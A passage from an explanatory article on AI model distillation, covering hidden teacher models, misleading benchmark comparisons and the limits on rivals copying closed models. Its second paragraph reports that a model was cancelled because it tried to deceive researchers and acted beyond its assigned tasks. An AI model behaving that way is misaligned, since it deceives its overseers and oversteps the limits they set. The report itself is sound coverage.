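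Claude Mythos Preview is one candidate. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, it limited access to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Stratechery suggests that Anthropic also limited access because it was already short of chips for its existing models and because doing so made Mythos harder for rivals to copy. None of these reasons would have stopped Anthropic from using Mythos internally as a teacher.

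OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company abandoned the launch because the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol came out that same week, so it could have been distilled from the cancelled model, the public GPT-6 Astra or neither. No public evidence favours any of these, but the cancelled model's reported behaviour would be a reason not to train another model on its outputs.

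Distillation looks more effective than it is when the teacher model is unreleased. Suppose the teacher scores 65 on a test, the public flagship scores 58 and the small student scores 57. Comparing the two public models suggests that distillation lost one point, when it lost eight. The public flagship might be another student of the same teacher. This doesn't affect which public model is better value, but it matters for predicting what the next round of distillation will achieve.

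However, a developer might do better to distill from a mid-sized model that customers can also buy than from a hidden flagship, because a stronger teacher sometimes produced a worse student in the controlled experiments.

### What rivals can copy from outside

A developer that distils its own model has full access to it. Erdil notes that the more complex methods rely on the teacher's internal states and probabilities. A rival usually has only the text the model produces, and often only part of that, because many providers hide the reasoning and show only a summary or the final answer.

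These limits rule out some of the most efficient methods. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for every token the student wrote. Some services return probabilities, as Erdil notes, but only for tokens their own model generated. A rival can instead ask the closed model to solve problems and train on the correct answers. DeepSeek did this with its own R1, but it had R1's full reasoning traces.

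Nobody outside the companies knows how much worse an imitator's model is for being trained without the original model's reasoning. The experiments with Qwen3 teachers suggest that the loss depends on the task and is greatest in areas such as mathematics. An imitator can recover part of the loss by asking the original model to explain its work in the visible answer, though the explanation may leave out false starts and corrections that a student model could learn from.

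Companies still seem willing to go to great trouble to get a large model's finished outputs. According to a statement quoted by Stratechery, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 20 times the number of samples DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. Rivals' models may therefore have some of Claude's abilities. But a small rival model that falls short of Claude is weak evidence about how well Anthropic could distil Claude itself.
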